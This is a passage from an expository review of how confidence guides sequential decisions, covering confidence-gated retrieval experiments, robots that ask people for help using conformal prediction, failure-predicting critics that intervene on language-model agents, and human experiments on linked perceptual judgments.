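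More generally, if a picture is right with probability q whichever alley is open, and the robot's confidence is p, the picture is worth q − p when q is greater than p, and nothing otherwise. A picture that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing to a robot that is 60% sure the left alley is open, because the robot would go left whatever the picture showed. The robot behind the van, which is 80% sure, has more to gain from looking than the robot in the fog, which is 60% sure.

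For an expert who is always right, q is 1 and the value is 1 − p, which depends only on confidence. This is why confidence was enough to decide when to ask in the earlier worked example.

Intervention advantage extends the idea to actions that do more than gather information, such as handing over the task or undoing the last step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defines it for an intervention i after a history h as

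Aᵢ(h) = E[U | intervene with i, h] − E[U | continue, h].

Here U is the final payoff, including any penalties. If the intervention only provides an observation, its advantage is the value of information minus the penalty for observing. If several interventions are possible, the agent should take the one with the largest advantage, or continue if no advantage is positive.

### Searching again

In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) tested using a language model's confidence alone to decide whether it searches again. For each question from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, MuSiQue, Chhikara prepared three batches of passages that mixed the necessary evidence with plausible distractors. Three models answered every question with no passages, then after one, two and three batches, and stated their confidence each time.

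Chhikara then replayed the stored answers under a fixed rule. The agent answers if its confidence is at least 70%, and otherwise takes the next batch. If its confidence is still below 70% after three batches, it doesn't answer. One version of the agent used raw confidence and the other used recalibrated confidence. Both had the same answers and passages available, so any difference in their behavior came from the recalibration.

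Chhikara fitted an isotonic regression to answers that the models gave before seeing any passages. Isotonic regression replaces reported confidence with observed success rates and never reverses the order of two reports. The table shows the ECE on new questions.

| Batches seen | Mistral Small 4: raw | Mistral Small 4: recalibrated | GPT-OSS-120B: raw | GPT-OSS-120B: recalibrated | Qwen3-235B: raw | Qwen3-235B: recalibrated |
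|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.442 | 0.025 | 0.277 | 0.025 | 0.255 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.274 | 0.181 | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.210 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.230 | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.146 |

By the third batch, recalibration made the error worse for all three models. The models had been very overconfident without passages, so the correction lowered their reported confidence a lot. But evidence improved the answers, and Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39% with no passages to 83% with three batches. If answers reported at 90% confidence are right half the time before any search and 85% of the time after three searches, a correction that turns 90% into 50% is accurate at first but 35 points too low after the third search.

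The next table shows how recalibration changed the agent's decisions. Each cell gives the result with raw confidence, then with recalibrated confidence. The last column is for an agent that always takes all three batches before answering.

| Model and dataset | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right answers, all questions | Searches per question | Right answers, always three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
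| Mistral, HotpotQA | 100.0% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS, HotpotQA | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5% |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS, MuSiQue | 91.4% → 36.0% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7% |
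| Qwen, MuSiQue | 95.4% → 65.3% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3% |

Recalibration always made the agent more selective, but whether that helped depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Per 100 MuSiQue questions, Mistral gave about 16 right and 84 wrong answers with raw confidence, and about 3 right and 4 wrong with recalibrated confidence. If searches don't affect the score, recalibration gives a better result when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.16 times the reward for a right one.

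On average, 17.7% of searches turned a wrong answer into a right one and 3.6% did the reverse. To decide well, an agent would have to recognize in advance the searches that would correct a wrong answer, and Chhikara did not test whether low confidence identifies them. Setting the number of searches by the question's length and by words such as "whose", without using confidence, produced more right answers than using recalibrated confidence in all six rows, but took more searches in four of them.

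The value of one search can also depend on the searches that follow. On HotpotQA, the second batch of passages slightly lowered accuracy for every model, while the third raised it by 12 to 17 percentage points. An agent that judged each search only by its immediate effect would have stopped after the first batch. The exact pattern probably reflects how Chhikara divided the passages into batches. These batches also contained the evidence needed to answer the questions, so a live search would probably help less often.

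### Robots that ask a person

A robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called KnowNo for such cases. The language models used in the paper are now old, but the method works with any model that gives probabilities.

The model proposes four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each of the five a probability. The robot keeps the options whose probability reaches a threshold. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

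Conformal prediction sets the threshold. Engineers collect N example scenarios, mark the right option in each, and record the probability that the model gave it. For a target error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th highest of these probabilities, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, k is 341. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It therefore reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that, with 99% probability, the guarantee holds for the particular scenarios they collected.

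This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. If the probabilities are poor, more options stay above the threshold, so the robot asks more questions. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time with either model, but it needed help in 86% of scenarios with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L.

Simeone shows that reporting a set of options can suit an agent that wants the best payoff it can guarantee with a given probability. Such an agent loses nothing by planning for the worst case in a well-chosen set. This result requires the set to contain the truth often enough for each observation, but conformal prediction ensures this only on average across observations. For example, if four in five instructions are clear, a robot could keep the right option for 95% of clear instructions and only 45% of ambiguous ones, and still reach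 85% overall.

A guarantee for single steps is weak over a whole task. If each of five independent steps keeps the right option 85% of the time, all five do so only 44% of the time. The ordinary guarantee from conformal prediction also doesn't cover steps that depend on earlier ones.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences. For each example task, they record the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, and they set the threshold from these values. In a new task, if the right option's lowest probability reaches the threshold, its probabilities at all other steps do too. With this threshold, the right option remains available at every step in at least 85% of tasks.

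The example tasks contain only correct actions. In a new task, as long as the right option remains, either the robot takes it or the person picks it, so the robot stays in the kind of situation the examples cover. The task counts as a failure as soon as the right option is missing. The method therefore avoids the usual problem of agents reaching situations where nobody has checked their confidence, but only if the person always chooses correctly.

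In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, its plans were right 76% of the time and it completed 74% of tasks. Without help, the figures were 41% and 38%. The robot asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so it relied heavily on the person. A simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a fixed total, had to ask at 72% of steps to get the same share of plans right.

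The guarantee also assumes that the robot identifies objects correctly and that its movements succeed. In the kitchen tests, 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The user can account for how much trouble a question causes and how harmful a mistake would be only by setting a single error rate. A robot with a 15% limit applies the same threshold to a choice between two napkins as to a choice involving the metal bowl.

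### Help that can fail

Later experiments with language-model agents used help that could be wrong. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict at each step whether an agent's run would fail. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

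The critic's predictions had an AUROC of 0.94, but acting on them often hurt performance. On HotpotQA, undoing actions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. No version of the system improved the performance of another agent, GLM-4.7. The AUROC may be high partly because the critic separates hard tasks from easy ones, as with the monitors in the last section.

Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention. If intervening rescues a share r of those runs and ruins a share d of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

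fr − (1 − f)d,

which is positive when f > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening should help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time. The formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points, and the best version in the pilot gained 4.7. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest gain was 2.8 points.

Calibrating the critic made little difference. On HotpotQA, success rates with the calibrated and uncalibrated versions differed by at most two percentage points. On the household tasks, the uncalibrated critic did slightly better in five of six comparisons. Vasudev and colleagues think this is because the calibrated critic intervened too rarely on tasks where the agent was probably going to fail.

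Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured intervention advantage directly. They repeatedly returned an agent to the same point in a simulated household task and tried three options: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. When a trained score put the risk of failure above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, so a high score alone was little help in choosing between them.

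A further experiment compared several scores trained with the same inputs and the same kind of model, differing only in what they predicted. Regret is the average payoff lost compared with the best option at each point. Decisions based on predicted failure had a regret of 0.513, compared with 0.094 for decisions based on the predicted payoff from handing over. In a related test, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged at 0.318.

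The researchers also tested 300 new tasks in which the agent could hand over to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, at any step.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Based on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The second policy completed more tasks with fewer handovers, but some of its higher payoff may have come from quitting at better times. A failure reduced the payoff by as much as a success increased it, and the policy averaged only 0.03 more than quitting immediately. The base agents were also small models that are now old.

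The benefit was much smaller when the help was weak. When the model could only check its own work and answer again, the new training reduced regret by 0.029 on math problems and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA reduction could be due to chance.

This kind of training requires records of what each option would have led to. Collecting them about doubled the computation needed to finish each run from the chosen point. In another experiment, a quarter of the extra records gave 92% of the improvement. The bigger obstacle is that engineers must be able to return to the same situation and try another option, which is easy in a simulated household but often impossible in real use.

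### People making linked decisions

*Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how people use their confidence in one decision to make the next. Three people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, then whether a second cloud was drifting up or down. They earned points only if both answers were right, and learned the result only at the end.

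The more confident people were in their first answer, the longer they spent on the second and the more often they got it right. The researchers estimated this confidence from similar trials in which people made only one judgment and then rated their confidence in it, rather than interrupting the sequence to ask.

Two results suggest that changes in attention alone didn't produce this pattern, although a distracted person might rush both answers. First, the difficulty of the first cloud affected the second answer, even though the difficulty of the two clouds was unrelated. Second, the effect disappeared between the last judgment of one trial and the first of the next, where one answer no longer affected the reward for the other.

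This behavior makes sense if time is costly. Let C be a person's confidence in the first answer and a(t) the chance of getting the second right after t seconds. If each second costs k, the expected payoff is

C · a(t) − kt.

Suppose waiting another half-second would raise the chance of a right second answer from 80% to 88% but subtract 0.06 from the reward. If C is 95%, the extra accuracy adds 0.076 to the expected reward, so waiting is worthwhile. If C is 60%, it adds only 0.048, so the person should answer now. The value of more evidence therefore depends on C, even when the chance that the second answer is right stays the same. C plays the same role as S, the chance that every other step succeeds, in the earlier rule for when to ask.

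Van den Berg and colleagues calculated the policy that earns the most reward per unit of time and found the same pattern in it. They don't claim that their subjects behaved optimally. The experiment had only three subjects, so it can't show how much people differ.

In *Discrete confidence levels revealed by sequential decisions*, Lisi, Mongillo and colleagues (2020) linked the two decisions differently. The correct second answer depended on whether the first answer was right, so confidence in the first was evidence about the second. Suppose the correct second answer is "up" if the first answer was right and "down" if it was wrong. A person who is 80% sure of the first answer starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "up". If the second cloud favors "down" by 3 to 1, "up" is still more likely. A person who sees the same cloud but is only 60% sure of the first answer starts with odds of 1.5 to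 1 and should answer "down".

People used their confidence to improve the second answer, but they fell short of this ideal. A model with a few separate levels of confidence explained their choices better than one with a continuous scale. According to *A compressed representation of confidence guides choices in sequential decisions*, an article about the study, two levels, high and low, were enough. Someone with only these two levels might treat 60% and 80% confidence alike and get one of the two cases above wrong.

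The confidence people report may also differ from the confidence they act on. In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, another experiment with two linked decisions, people gave too little weight to prior information when they chose an answer, but more weight when they rated their confidence. An experimenter who looked only at the ratings would overestimate how well people used prior information in their choices.

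Lisi (2025) infers people's confidence from their choices to separate two kinds of error. Confidence bias is a systematic distortion, such as regular overconfidence, and confidence noise is random variation between trials. Recalibration could correct much of the bias but can't remove the noise.

Confidence also affects whether people gather more evidence. In *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, people chose repeatedly between two lotteries and rated each lottery's value and their confidence in that value. The paper argues that this confidence plays a key role in whether people explore or take the option that looks best.

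### Assessing oneself once or repeatedly

A single rating at the end of a task doesn't show how confidence changed during it. Suppose two students each say they got 70% of a set of equations right. If asked after each equation, one would have reported 70% confidence every time, while the other would have reported 90% on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. Only the second student's ratings of individual equations would help decide which ones to check.

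In *A rational model of sequential self-assessment*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths modeled confidence judgments that people made throughout a task. The model estimates each person's bias, sensitivity and responsiveness. Bias is a general tendency to over- or underestimate one's ability, sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and responsiveness is how much a person's beliefs change with the latest evidence. Models of one-off judgments estimate only bias and sensitivity, and only for a whole population. When they fitted the model to data from people solving algebraic equations, all three varied meaningfully between individuals.

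### An artificial agent that adjusts its caution

*Towards metacognitive agents* (Pesquet and Alexandre, 2025) presents an artificial agent that uses confidence to control how much evidence it gathers. The agent judges whether dots are moving left or right, a task like the first judgment in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment. One counter adds up the evidence for left and another adds up the evidence for right. The agent answers when either counter reaches a threshold.

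The agent's confidence is the difference between the two counters. A second component uses this confidence to adjust the threshold and the speed at which evidence adds up. Low confidence should make the agent wait longer, and high confidence should make it answer sooner.

In the first results, the agent was more confident and quicker when most dots moved together than when their movement was more random. But an agent with a fixed threshold would also take longer with more random movement, because weak evidence takes longer to reach any threshold. Pesquet and Alexandre give no accuracy figures and no comparison with such an agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much using confidence helped.

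Low confidence makes this agent gather more evidence, but it made the people in van den Berg and colleagues' experiment gather less. Both responses can be reasonable. The agent doubts the kind of judgment it is still making, which more evidence can improve. The people doubted an earlier answer that they could no longer change, so they had less to gain from getting the next one right.
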